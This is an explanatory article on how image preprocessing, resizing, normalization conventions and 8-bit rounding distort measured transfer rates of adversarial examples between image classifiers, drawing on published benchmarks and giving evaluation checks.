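# How preprocessing, image resolution and 8-bit rounding change measured transfer of adversarial examples

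## What a transfer rate measures and what happens to the image on the way

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that somebody has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. A person would still give the altered image its old label and may not notice the change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) first described such images for deep neural networks. It also reported transfer, in which images built to fool one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different data.

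Some early transfer rates come from small networks that read handwritten digits. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled it every time, and a second network, with layers of 100 units, misread 20.3% of them. When digits were altered to fool the second network, the first misread only 6.6%. Random noise with a larger average size than either set of perturbations caused no errors in either network, so the size of the perturbations alone does not explain the errors.

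Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot see inside a model can make an adversarial image using another model, called the surrogate. The attacker has the surrogate's weights and can compute gradients through it. The victim is the model that receives the finished image. In the strict version of this setting, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) spells out, the attacker sends the victim no queries while making the image. Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the term "targeted attack". A targeted attack tries to make the victim output a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.

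### The budget

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image $x'$ and the clean image $x$, written $\delta = x' - x$. The perturbation budget, epsilon or $\epsilon$, is the largest size the perturbation may have. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the two measures of size used below. The maximum-change norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may use the full budget. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, combines all the changes, so a large change in one place leaves less of the budget for the rest.

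Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers often rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of "16/255" lets an attack change each value by up to 16 levels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review that ran a large collection of attacks under common conditions, uses this budget. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) allows either 8 levels or a Euclidean budget of 5 on the 0-to-1 scale. These two kinds of budget are hard to compare by eye. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a Euclidean budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 3.3 levels, while changing every value by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 12.2.

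### Counting successes

A transfer rate is the share of adversarial images made on the surrogate that the victim misclassifies (or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the attacker's chosen class). The rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose someone attacks 100 images, 80 of which the victim classified correctly before the attack. Afterwards the victim misclassifies 50, including 32 it used to get right and 18 it already got wrong. The attack fooled the surrogate on 90 images, and 48 of those also fooled the victim.

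- Over all images, the rate is 50/100, or 50%.
- Over images the victim originally got right, it is 32/80, or 40%.
- Over images that fooled the surrogate, it is 48/90, or 53%.

All of these conventions are in current use. Wang and colleagues divide by the whole set of adversarial images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the victim-correct basis because it separates failures caused by the attack from errors the detector already made. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" over the images that fooled the surrogate. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, add a version restricted to images that both models get right, and warn that the choice changes results by whole percentage points. Li and colleagues keep only images that every victim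 classifies correctly, which makes the first two rates equal. They report the victim's remaining accuracy, so a low number means a strong attack.

Before attributing a five-point gap between two papers' transfer rates to JPEG compression, a reader should check that both rates use the same denominator.

### The attacks

Most attacks in this literature follow the gradient of the surrogate's loss $J$, a number that grows as the surrogate becomes more wrong about the true label $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

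$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Each value moves up or down by the full budget, whichever direction raises the loss.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the iterative version (I-FGSM), which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as nearly the same procedure, started from a random point inside the budget. The momentum version (MI-FGSM), introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), steadies the step direction by keeping a decaying sum of past gradients and stepping along the sign of that sum.

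Minimum-distortion attacks turn the problem round. They do not use up a fixed budget; they look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues worked this way, and the best-known later example is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x + \delta),$$

where $g$ falls to zero or below exactly when the surrogate outputs the class the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ sets how much that matters against keeping the change small. (Carlini and Wagner write $f$ for $g$.) With the attack's confidence setting at zero, the search has no reason to go any further once the surrogate has changed its answer.

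Wang and colleagues ran the three sign-gradient attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate, a standard convolutional network, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6 levels. Success rates, in percent:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
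| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Strength on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer. I-FGSM beats the surrogate almost every time and then does worse than the crude one-step attack on all three victims shown. Dong and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2017, and put it down to the iterative attack overfitting: it exploits quirks of one particular network. (The one-step attack even fooled VGG-16 more often than the ResNet-50 that supplied its gradients.)

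### From the attacker's array to the victim's first layer

So far the adversarial image has gone straight from one network to another. In practice something usually sits in between. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write the victim as $f \circ t$: first a preprocessor $t$, then the classifier $f$. For a transfer test it helps to take $t$ apart. If the attacker saves the image to a file and the victim loads it, the victim's answer is

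$$f_v(N_v(C_v(R_v(D(E(Q(x'))))))).$$

Reading from the inside out, $Q$ rounds the pixels to whole levels, $E$ encodes them as a file, $D$ decodes the file, $R_v$ resizes, $C_v$ crops, $N_v$ rescales and normalizes the values, and $f_v$ is the victim network. While making the image, the attacker typically works with something much shorter:

$$f_s(N_s(x')).$$

| Step | Victim's chain | Attacker's chain |
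|---|---|---|
| Rounding, $Q$ | Whole levels, 0 to 255 | None; pixels are real numbers |
| Encoding and decoding, $E$, $D$ | PNG, JPEG or another format | None; the array stays in memory |
| Resizing, $R$ | The victim's prescribed size and interpolation | At most once, on the clean image |
| Cropping, $C$ | Often a centre crop | Often none |
| Normalization, $N$ | The victim's constants | The surrogate's constants |
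| Network, $f$ | The victim's weights | The surrogate's weights |

The two chains can differ in every row, but people who quote a transfer rate usually have only the last row in mind.

The differences are easy to miss because each looks like a minor implementation detail. For example, an attack's step size can determine whether its images need rounding. Kurakin and colleagues started from whole-number pixels and moved them one level per step, so their intermediate images also had whole-number pixels. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel that goes up nine times and down once ends 12.8 levels above where it began, and an 8-bit file can't store that value because it holds only whole numbers.

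Resizing and cropping also change the image. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50* lists two sets of trained weights. The pipeline for one resizes images to 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 by 224, while the other resizes to 232 before the same crop. An adversarial image that is already 224 by 224 is therefore enlarged and then loses its border. About 77% of its area reaches the network in the first case and about 93% in the second. Naming the target only as "ResNet-50" doesn't identify which pipeline was used. According to PyTorch's documentation, there is no standard way to preprocess images, because it depends on how a given model was trained.

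Even a careful benchmark has to choose an image size. Wang and colleagues start with images of 299 by 299 pixels and shrink them all to 224 by 224. Inception v3, one of their victim models, has a native resolution of 299 by 299, so either the images are resized again before they reach it or the network runs at a non-native resolution. The 37.4% in the table includes the effect of whichever happened.

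Direct-array evaluation passes the attacker's floating-point array straight to the victim network without saving a file. In its simplest form, the chain reduces to $f_v(N_v(x'))$. Saved-file evaluation writes an ordinary image file and lets the victim load it through its own pipeline, so every step in the chain applies.

Much of the trouble arises because $t$ usually maps many different inputs to the same processed image. If it does this to the clean and adversarial versions of a picture, so that $t(x') = t(x)$, the victim's output is the same for both, whatever network it contains. Sitawarin and colleagues studied attacks that query the victim repeatedly, a different setting from transfer. They found that a single preprocessor in front of the classifier could make these attacks up to seven times less effective, because the attacks tried changes that the preprocessor discarded.

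### How the chain becomes a confound

A transfer test is supposed to change only the network, from $f_s$ to $f_v$. If the pipeline changes too, it is a confound, meaning something that changes together with the thing under study and affects the same result. The reported transfer rate then partly reflects the pipeline as well as the two models. Likewise, if one victim crops its input and another does not, the difference between their rates reflects both architecture and cropping.

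Measured transfer depends on the models and the attack as well as the image pipeline. Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM against the same four victims from two surrogates. Average success was 44.0% with an ordinary surrogate and 76.0% with one trained partly on adversarial examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the popular untargeted test with a budget of 16 levels can overestimate transferability, because a well-chosen surrogate can score highly under such permissive conditions. Papers normally report the surrogate and the budget, but they may not report how the images were saved.

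A transfer rate is deflated when it is lower than the rate the two networks would produce if the perturbation arrived intact. It is inflated when it is higher than the rate the real victim would produce with its whole pipeline in place. These definitions deliberately use different reference points, so a direct-array rate of 40% can be a good measurement of two networks and still be inflated as a forecast for a service that recompresses every upload.

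A processing step deflates the measured transfer rate when it erases the perturbation before the image reaches the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range. If a clean pixel is at level 120 and the attacker moves it to 120.4, rounding returns it to 120. Rounding does little to an attack that changes pixels by 16 levels, but it may considerably weaken a minimum-distortion attack. Carlini and Wagner warned that at the small distortions their attack reaches, rounding effects "cannot be ignored".

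*MissClick* (2026) shows how large erasure can be at another step. It attacks models that look at a screenshot and output where to click. On one of them, OS-Atlas, untargeted success fell from 75.07% to below 21% after either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur that the attack had not allowed for. Targeted success fell below 5%. The victim model stayed the same, so the drop came from processing the image and not from a failure to transfer. If a different model had been behind the JPEG step, someone could easily have read the 21% as evidence that the attack doesn't transfer.

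Kurakin and colleagues measure this kind of loss with the destruction rate. They start with the images that the model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when adversarial, apply the transformation to the adversarial versions, and count the share that the model now classifies correctly. The complement of this rate is retention, the share of successful adversarial images that still succeed after the transformation.

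Leaving out a preprocessing step that the real victim applies inflates the measured transfer rate. Li and colleagues found that many earlier transfer papers fed their images to the victim network directly or only resized them. To measure the effect, they made I-FGSM images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 levels and tested the same images with and without the victims' official preprocessing. Average victim accuracy was 86.16% without it and 87.79% with it, so the error rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. The 1.6-point difference is roughly an eighth of the apparent successes. Some of it might not come from the attack, since a network can make more ordinary mistakes on images at a scale its own pipeline would never produce. Testing the clean images both ways would separate the two effects.

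## Deciding whether the victim's own preprocessing belongs in the test

Anyone who runs a transfer test has to choose where the adversarial image enters the victim's pipeline, and three choices are common. Direct-array evaluation passes the array straight to the victim model. A resize-only test scales the array to the victim's input size but skips the rest of the pipeline. Saved-file evaluation saves the image and runs the file through the victim's full official pipeline.

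Feeding image arrays directly to the networks suits a researcher who wants to know how similar two networks are. For example, the researcher may want to know whether a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another) has the same weaknesses as a convolutional network. If both receive identical pixels, a difference in their error rates comes from the networks. With each network's official pipeline, the difference could also come from preprocessing, because the two pipelines might treat the image differently.

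A company that wants to know whether strangers can fool its classifier needs to test the full pipeline, because the pipeline processes an attacker's uploaded picture before the network receives it. A direct-array rate applies to an attacker who can write numbers straight into the network's input, which is realistic for someone running the model on their own machine but not for someone using a website.

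The resize-only test exists largely for a practical reason. Convolutional networks usually accept images of many sizes, while many vision transformers accept only one, so an evaluator who wants both in the same table has to resize something. It looks like a sensible compromise, but it treats victims unequally. Take an adversarial image of 224 by 224 pixels and two victims, a ResNet-50 whose pipeline resizes to 256 and an Inception v3:

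| Design | What reaches ResNet-50 | What reaches Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct array | The 224 by 224 array, unchanged | The 224 by 224 array, unchanged but below native resolution |
| Resize only | The 224 by 224 array, unchanged | The array enlarged to 299 by 299 |
| Saved file, official pipeline | Rounded pixels, enlarged to 256, cropped to 224 | Rounded pixels, enlarged, cropped to 299 |

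In the resize-only row, the perturbation reaches ResNet-50 intact but is interpolated before it reaches Inception v3, and interpolation tends to weaken fine pixel patterns. If Inception v3 then looks more robust, the resizing may be part of the reason.

The official pipeline isn't necessarily realistic either. Its designers expected photographs, which are usually larger than the network's input, so it usually shrinks them. Benchmark images are often small enough that the pipeline enlarges them instead, which would rarely happen to a real upload. A company may also deploy published weights with its own loading code. Still, the official pipeline is a much better guess than no pipeline for forecasting risk.

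### The TA-Bench comparison

Li and colleagues tested this choice directly in their benchmark, TA-Bench, by comparing results with and without official preprocessing. They found that some earlier papers fed images straight into the victims, including those behind well-known methods such as variance tuning and Admix. The papers behind FIA and NAA only resized the images.

Their own I-FGSM attack on the ResNet-50 surrogate took 100 steps of one level each. The victims were nine other ImageNet classifiers, ranging from VGG-19 to recent vision transformers. They picked 5,000 images at random from those in the ImageNet validation set that every victim classifies correctly.

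The attacker in this set-up knows nothing about the victim's pipeline and so can't imitate it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that the attacker resize images to the surrogate's default size and not crop them. An evaluator can thus include the victim's preprocessing in the test without giving the attacker any knowledge of it.

Preprocessing raised average victim accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, reducing mistakes from roughly 6,230 to 5,490 across nine victims and 5,000 images. Li and colleagues conclude that leaving preprocessing out overestimates how vulnerable the victims are, and they report similar results with other surrogates and attacks.

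Ordinary mistakes on clean images may account for part of the gap. How much depends on which pipeline Li and colleagues used to select the 5,000 images, which they don't state. Since they follow the official preprocessing everywhere else, they probably used it here too. If so, the selection guarantees that every victim classifies all the clean images correctly with preprocessing, but not when the images are fed in directly. The main text doesn't report clean accuracy for direct feeding.

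Even a few such mistakes would matter. Suppose direct feeding makes a victim misclassify 50 of the 5,000 clean images. The victim would also misclassify most of the adversarial versions of those 50, whether or not the perturbation did anything. Those errors could account for up to 1 percentage point of the 1.63-point gap. The actual amount would be lower, because the attack would have fooled some of those 50 through the official pipeline anyway. If the selection had instead used direct feeding, the bias would run the other way, and preprocessing would weaken the attack by more than 1.63 points.

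Testing the clean images with and without the victim's preprocessing, and counting only those the victim classifies correctly both times, takes one extra forward pass per image and condition, which is far less computation than 100 gradient steps.

Even at face value, the effect is small compared with the choice of attack. When Li and colleagues replaced plain I-FGSM with their best combination of image augmentations and momentum, on the same surrogate and with the same budget, average victim accuracy fell from 87.79% to 35.70%. A missing centre crop is therefore unlikely to make a weak attack look strong, but it can affect comparisons between attacks of similar strength. In the same benchmark, ILA, LGV and LinBP leave the victims with 74.76%, 74.84% and 75.84% accuracy when run from ResNet-50. These results are within 1.1 points of one another, which is less than the gap between the two ways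 of feeding in the I-FGSM images. A reader who took one attack's result from a paper that feeds images in directly and another's from a paper that uses full preprocessing could easily rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues describe the victim's side from the resize onward and do not mention rounding the pixels or writing a file. They may therefore have applied the official resize and crop to an array still in memory, which would place their test between the designs in the table. Rounding would probably have weakened this particular attack only slightly, because the attack changes pixels in steps of one level, so pixels that start as whole numbers stay whole.

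### A contest that fixed the interface

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and unusually clean way of handling the problem, used in a competition that Google Brain organized for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. Teams submitted attack programs, which received images and returned altered ones, and defence programs, which received images and returned labels. The organizers ran all the programs themselves, in batches of 100 images with a limit of 500 seconds per batch.

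For each batch the organizers drew a budget at random from 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels and told the attack program what it was. Afterwards they projected every returned image back into that budget, so a program that overstepped gained nothing. Then each defence classified the images from every attack. An untargeted attack $a$ received the score

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big],$$

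where $D$ is the set of defences, $N$ the number of images, $I_k$ the $k$-th image and $y_k$ its true label. The bracket equals 1 when the defence is wrong and 0 otherwise. This is an average transfer rate over all images and all victims.

Because $d$ takes an image and returns a label, it corresponds to the whole victim $f \circ t$, including both preprocessor and network. Any resizing was the responsibility of the team that wrote the defence, so evaluators did not have to decide whether to include it in the test. The budget applied to the image as the attacker supplied it, before the victim processed it.

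Several of the best defences relied heavily on this freedom. The second-placed team put two random steps in front of an existing network trained partly on adversarial examples. The first step resized the image to a random size from 310 to 330 pixels, and the second padded it with zeros to 331 by 331. The program averaged its predictions over 30 such random versions, flipping some of them. It classified 92.4% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the same kind of network without the added steps, which cut errors by about two thirds.

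That effect is much larger than the one in TA-Bench, but it comes from a different kind of preprocessing. The team chose its steps to disrupt perturbations, the attackers didn't know about them, and averaging 30 predictions may help by itself. An ordinary resize and crop has none of these advantages. Still, the result shows how inaccurate a direct-array test could be for a victim of this kind.

The effect also depends on the network behind the preprocessor. The fourth-placed defence ran the image through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window, and then passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. In tests of this defence, the filter made the adversarially trained networks much harder to fool but barely changed the error rate of an ordinary Inception v4. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of a preprocessing step on one victim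 and subtract it from the transfer rates of the others.

The report is less clear about what counts as an "image". Kurakin and colleagues define a digital attack as one in which the adversary chooses the exact float32 values (32-bit floating-point numbers) that enter the model. Their real-world example is uploading a PNG to a web service. An ordinary 8-bit PNG can't hold arbitrary float32 values, so the definition describes direct-array evaluation, while the example describes saved-file evaluation. The report's rules don't name a file format. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on transferable attacks from the following year, describes the same format, with images as input and images or labels as output, and gives the budget as a whole number of levels from 4 to 16. Such a budget suits 8-bit images but doesn't force an attack to return whole-number pixels.

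### What recent papers state

Researchers still use the 1,000 development images that the competition's organizers released, usually under the name "ImageNet-compatible dataset", but they follow its protocol less often. They now tend to run the surrogate and victims in their own code, where images don't have to pass through a fixed interface.

Recent efforts to improve evaluation have mostly concentrated on other problems. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and recommended that evaluators plot transfer against the number of iterations, give similar attacks equal settings, and measure visibility in more than one way. Its guidelines don't mention the victim's ordinary preprocessing, and the study includes bit-depth reduction and random resizing only as defences. Researchers often seem to think of preprocessing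 as something a defender adds, although nearly every published classifier comes with some.

Zhao and colleagues also attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose pipeline outsiders can't inspect, so at least one of their victims was tested with its full pipeline. They also note that attacks commonly use only the sign of the gradient, partly to keep the image within its original 8-bit values. That works if the step is a whole number of levels. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, doesn't list preprocessing among the three ways in which earlier tests were too optimistic. Those concern the choice of surrogates, the absence of robust victims, and whether querying the victim helps at all.

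Two papers from 2026 leave the victims' preprocessing unclear. Wang and colleagues resize all their images from 299 by 299 to 224 by 224. They give the budget, the step size and the formula for the success rate, but their evaluation settings don't specify whether they save the adversarial images or what each victim does to its input. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, set the resolution to 299 by 299. They write that they apply the attack in the "digital image domain", which could mean a file or an array. Four of their eight victims are transformer-based, and the usual pretrained versions of at least two of these, ViT and PiT, take images of 224 by 224. The images are presumably resized for these models, but the description of the set-up doesn't include this step.

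Both papers report MI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 surrogate, with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Four victims appear in both under the same name. Success rates, in percent:

| Victim | Wang and colleagues, 224 by 224 | Liang and colleagues, 299 by 299 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 82.7 |
| Inception v3 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 21.1 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 19.1 |

Two versions of what sounds like the same test differ by 29 points on MobileNet-v2. Image size can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because the networks have the same names but may not have the same trained weights, and different weights can change a transfer rate a great deal. The step sizes also differ. Liang and colleagues move each pixel by 2 levels per step, so a pixel can reach the perturbation limit in eight steps, while Wang and colleagues use 1.6 levels, so a pixel reaches it only if all ten steps go in the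 same direction. A generally stronger attack in one of the papers can't be the whole explanation either, because the difference on PiT runs in the opposite direction from the other three networks.

The step size also affects how much saving the images to an 8-bit file would change them. Steps of 2 levels from a whole-number image end on whole numbers, so saving Liang and colleagues' images should change little if the attack starts from the original 299-by-299 pixels. Wang and colleagues' steps of 1.6 levels generally end between whole numbers, and their resizing may have moved the starting pixels off whole numbers too. Neither paper saved its images, and that could matter in one and make no difference in the other. To find out what caused the 29 points, someone would have to run one set of weights at both image sizes and keep everything else the same.

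## Matching pixel ranges and normalization

Two apparently identical tests can differ in image size and in the scale of each network's input values. Most classifiers expect some rescaled version of the 0-to-255 pixel values in an image file. If an evaluator gets the rescaling wrong, the code usually still runs and returns a plausible transfer rate.

### The main conventions

Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, implements three preprocessing conventions, called "tf", "torch" and "caffe" after other machine learning frameworks. The first maps pixel levels to the range from -1 to 1. The second divides them by 255, subtracts each colour channel's mean over the ImageNet photographs and divides by that channel's standard deviation. The third reverses the channels from red-green-blue to blue-green-red and subtracts the ImageNet means without scaling.

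Two simpler conventions complete the list. Attack libraries mostly work with values from 0 to 1, which PyTorch's pipelines also produce on the way to the mean-and-deviation form. Some Keras models take the raw levels and do the rest internally. With $p$ for the pixel level and $c$ for the channel:

| Network input | Formula | Where it occurs | A change of 8 levels becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $p/255$ | Attack libraries | 0.0314 |
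| -1 to 1 | $p/127.5 - 1$ | Keras ResNetV2, some vision transformers | 0.0627 |
| Mean and deviation | $(p/255 - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$ | PyTorch ResNet-50, Inception v3 | 0.137 red, 0.140 green, 0.139 blue |
| Mean-subtracted, blue-green-red | $p - m_c$ | Keras ResNet | 8 |
| Raw levels | $p$ | Keras EfficientNet, ConvNeXt | 8 |

In red-green-blue order, $\mu = (0.485, 0.456, 0.406)$, $\sigma = (0.229, 0.224, 0.225)$ and $m = (123.68, 116.779, 103.939)$. The means $m$ are nearly equal to $255\mu$.

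A model's name isn't enough to tell which row applies. According to Keras' *ResNet models*, ResNet50 takes mean-subtracted blue-green-red values and ResNet50V2 takes values from -1 to 1, while PyTorch's ResNet-50 takes values normalized with means and standard deviations. A forum thread, *Input format for pretrained torchvision models*, quotes earlier documentation in which all of PyTorch's pretrained models need the same normalization, but PyTorch no longer guarantees this.

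The default normalization in timm, a large collection of pretrained image models, can also be wrong for a particular model. According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, the function that builds a preprocessing pipeline uses the ImageNet means and standard deviations unless the user supplies others. But a Hugging Face configuration for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 lists 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation, which scales pixel values to the range from -1 to 1. A separate timm function reads the right settings from the model's configuration.

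Other models do some of the preprocessing internally. Keras' *EfficientNet models* contain their own rescaling layer, so the preprocessing function that comes with them does nothing. Keras' ConvNeXt models also include a normalization layer. A reply in the forum thread *Question about inception v3 model* explains that the weights for PyTorch's Inception v3 came from Google and require input values from -1 to 1. The pipeline in PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3* still normalizes images with the usual means and standard deviations, and the model then converts the results to that range.

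PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* shows the same conversion for GoogLeNet, an earlier Inception network. If $v = p/255$ and the pipeline has produced $z = (v - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$, the model computes

$$z\,\frac{\sigma_c}{0.5} + \frac{\mu_c - 0.5}{0.5} = \frac{v - 0.5}{0.5}.$$

The code turns this conversion on when it loads the pretrained weights itself. If someone builds a GoogLeNet without pretrained weights and then loads the same weights from a local file, the conversion stays off by default.

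### Converting the budget

All of these conventions have the form $z = a_c p + b_c$, apart from the order of the channels. For a clean level $p$ and an adversarial level $p'$,

$$z' - z = (a_c p' + b_c) - (a_c p + b_c) = a_c (p' - p).$$

The offset cancels in the difference between the adversarial and clean images, so the means don't affect the budget. A budget of $\epsilon$ levels becomes $a_c\epsilon$, where $a_c$ is $1/255$ for the 0-to-1 range, $1/127.5$ for the range from -1 to 1, and $1/(255\sigma_c)$ for normalization by mean and standard deviation.

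For example, a change of 8 levels is $8/255 = 0.0314$ in the 0-to-1 range and $0.0314/0.229 = 0.137$ in the normalized red channel. If the 0.0314 limit is applied directly to normalized values, the attack can change red by at most $0.0314 \times 0.229 \times 255 = 1.8$ levels, and green and blue by about the same. In the range from -1 to 1, an unscaled 16/255 permits 8 levels. For a model that takes raw levels as input, 8/255 permits only 0.03 of a level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the perturbation.

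These mistakes all lower the measured transfer rate. The reverse mistake, correctly computing 0.137 but applying it to pixel values from 0 to 1, raises the rate because it allows changes of up to 35 levels.

The step size needs the same conversion. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6 levels with a budget of 16. If an evaluator converts the budget but leaves the step at 1.6/255 in normalized space, each step changes the red channel by 0.37 levels. Ten steps can therefore change it by at most 3.7 of the 16 levels allowed.

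If the evaluator converts the budget, the step and the limits on valid pixels separately for each channel, I-FGSM produces the same image in pixel space and normalized space, apart from floating-point error, because dividing by a positive $\sigma_c$ doesn't change the sign of a gradient. A Euclidean budget can't be converted exactly to a single number, because the three channel standard deviations differ slightly and a sphere in pixel space becomes an ellipsoid in normalized space. A Euclidean budget of 5 in the 0-to-1 range, applied by mistake to normalized values, shrinks to about 1.1 in the 0-to-1 range.

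### What each mistake does to the rate

To see what a wrongly normalized network receives, it helps to translate its input back into pixels. For a network that expects means and deviations, an input of $z$ corresponds to the pixel level $255(\sigma_c z + \mu_c)$. In the red channel:

| What happens | Levels 0 to 255 arrive as | A change of 8 levels acts like |
|---|---|---|
| Correct normalization | 0 to 255 | 8 |
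| No normalization (values from 0 to 1) | 124 to 182 | 1.8 |
| Values from -1 to 1 | 65 to 182 | 3.7 |
| Normalization applied twice | -540 to 573 | 35 |

Skipping normalization gives the network a washed-out grey picture with a faint perturbation, while normalizing twice gives it a picture with extreme contrast and a large perturbation. Each mistake scales the perturbation and the contrast by the same factor, so the last column alone is not enough to conclude that skipping normalization weakens the attack or that normalizing twice strengthens it.

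Normalizing the victim's inputs incorrectly tends to make it misclassify more clean images, which inflates an untargeted transfer rate computed over all images. Counting only images that the victim classifies correctly under the same wrong normalization excludes these errors, but the rate could still rise or fall because the network is processing unfamiliar inputs. Wrong normalization on the surrogate probably lowers transfer, because the gradients come from a network that is performing poorly.

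Normalizing the victim's input with the surrogate's statistics causes a milder version of the same problem. If the surrogate is a PyTorch ResNet-50 and the victim is a vision transformer that expects values from -1 to 1, the surrogate's normalization makes the red contrast of the victim's input about 2.2 times too high, so a perturbation of 8 levels in that channel acts like one of 17. The same mismatch affects the locally loaded GoogLeNet because its internal conversion is off.

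Double normalization is especially easy to cause in Keras when a test has several victims, because the preprocessing function overwrites its input array if the data types are compatible. If an evaluator calls the function on a floating-point NumPy array of adversarial images for ResNet50V2, then calls it again on the same array for ResNet152V2, the second call squeezes every value into the range from -1.008 to -0.992, which is almost uniform black. The second victim will then probably produce nearly the same output for every image, so its untargeted transfer rate will be close to 100% and its targeted rate close to zero, regardless of the attack. Copying the array before each call prevents this.

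Swapped colour channels are harder to notice from clean accuracy, because a network can still recognize many objects in the wrong colours. The image library OpenCV loads pictures in blue-green-red order, whereas PyTorch's pretrained models expect red-green-blue. The perturbation keeps its size, but the part meant for the red channel arrives in the blue one. The swap should cause the victim model to make some extra errors on clean images and also disrupt the perturbation, so measured transfer could rise or fall.

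Clipping to the 0-to-1 range after normalization damages the adversarial image itself. A normalized red channel runs from about -2.1 to 2.2, so clipping it to 0 and 1 raises every value below level 124 to 124 and lowers every value above level 182 to 182. A black pixel's red value therefore changes by 124 levels, far beyond any usual budget. This inflates the untargeted rate. Running the same code with a budget of zero would reveal the error, because the "adversarial" images would still differ from the clean ones.

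A PyTorch forum post shows how hard these effects are to separate afterwards. In *Pre-trained googlenet performance dropped when the input image was normalized with imagenet statistics*, a user training a network to generate perturbations against GoogLeNet reports a far better fooling rate with inputs from 0 to 1 than with normalized inputs. Given GoogLeNet's internal conversion, the normalized inputs were presumably the correct ones. The washed-out 0-to-1 pictures may have caused errors even without a perturbation. Alternatively, if the user applied the same numerical budget to both kinds of input, the perturbation was over four times larger relative to the picture's contrast with 0-to-1 inputs. The user hadn't measured clean accuracy, and the post doesn't give the budget.

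*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) points out that most attacks target only the network and ignore the normalization in front of it, but the losses it measures come from converting pixels back to whole numbers. Neither this paper nor the model documentation and forum posts measure how much a normalization mistake changes a transfer rate, so the signs given here rest on arithmetic and reasoning.

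### Two separate checks

Checking accuracy on clean images catches most cases where a victim model's input is badly normalized. The evaluator runs unaltered images through the same code that will receive the adversarial ones and compares the accuracy with the published figure, such as 77.3% for PyTorch's Inception v3 or 69.8% for its GoogLeNet. For a fair comparison, the images have to come from the ImageNet validation set. With 1,000 random images, chance alone can move the result by about 2.6 points either way, so catching a mild fault such as swapped channels may require more images.

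The surrogate needs this check too, even if attacks on it have a high success rate. An attack can easily fool a wrongly normalized network when it is computed using the same wrong normalization.

Clean accuracy can't reveal a wrong perturbation budget, because clean images contain no perturbation. The victim can match its published accuracy exactly even if the attack changes pixels by at most 1.8 levels and the paper reports a budget of 8. Success on the surrogate is also weak evidence that the budget is right, because an iterative attack follows the surrogate's gradients and may need very little change to fool it.

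The budget has to be read off the saved pixels. The evaluator writes the clean starting image and the adversarial image to a lossless format such as PNG, loads both as whole numbers, and takes the largest absolute difference in each channel. (The subtraction needs signed integers. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 120 minus 122 is 254.) For an intended budget of 16 levels, the usual readings are:

- 16 if the budget is right and the attack uses all of it.
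- 8 if somebody applied 16/255 in the range from -1 to 1.
- 4 if somebody applied 16/255 or its step size to mean-and-deviation values, since 3.7 rounds to 4.
- 0 if somebody applied 16/255 to raw levels.
- Around 100 or more if the code clipped normalized values to the 0-to-1 range.
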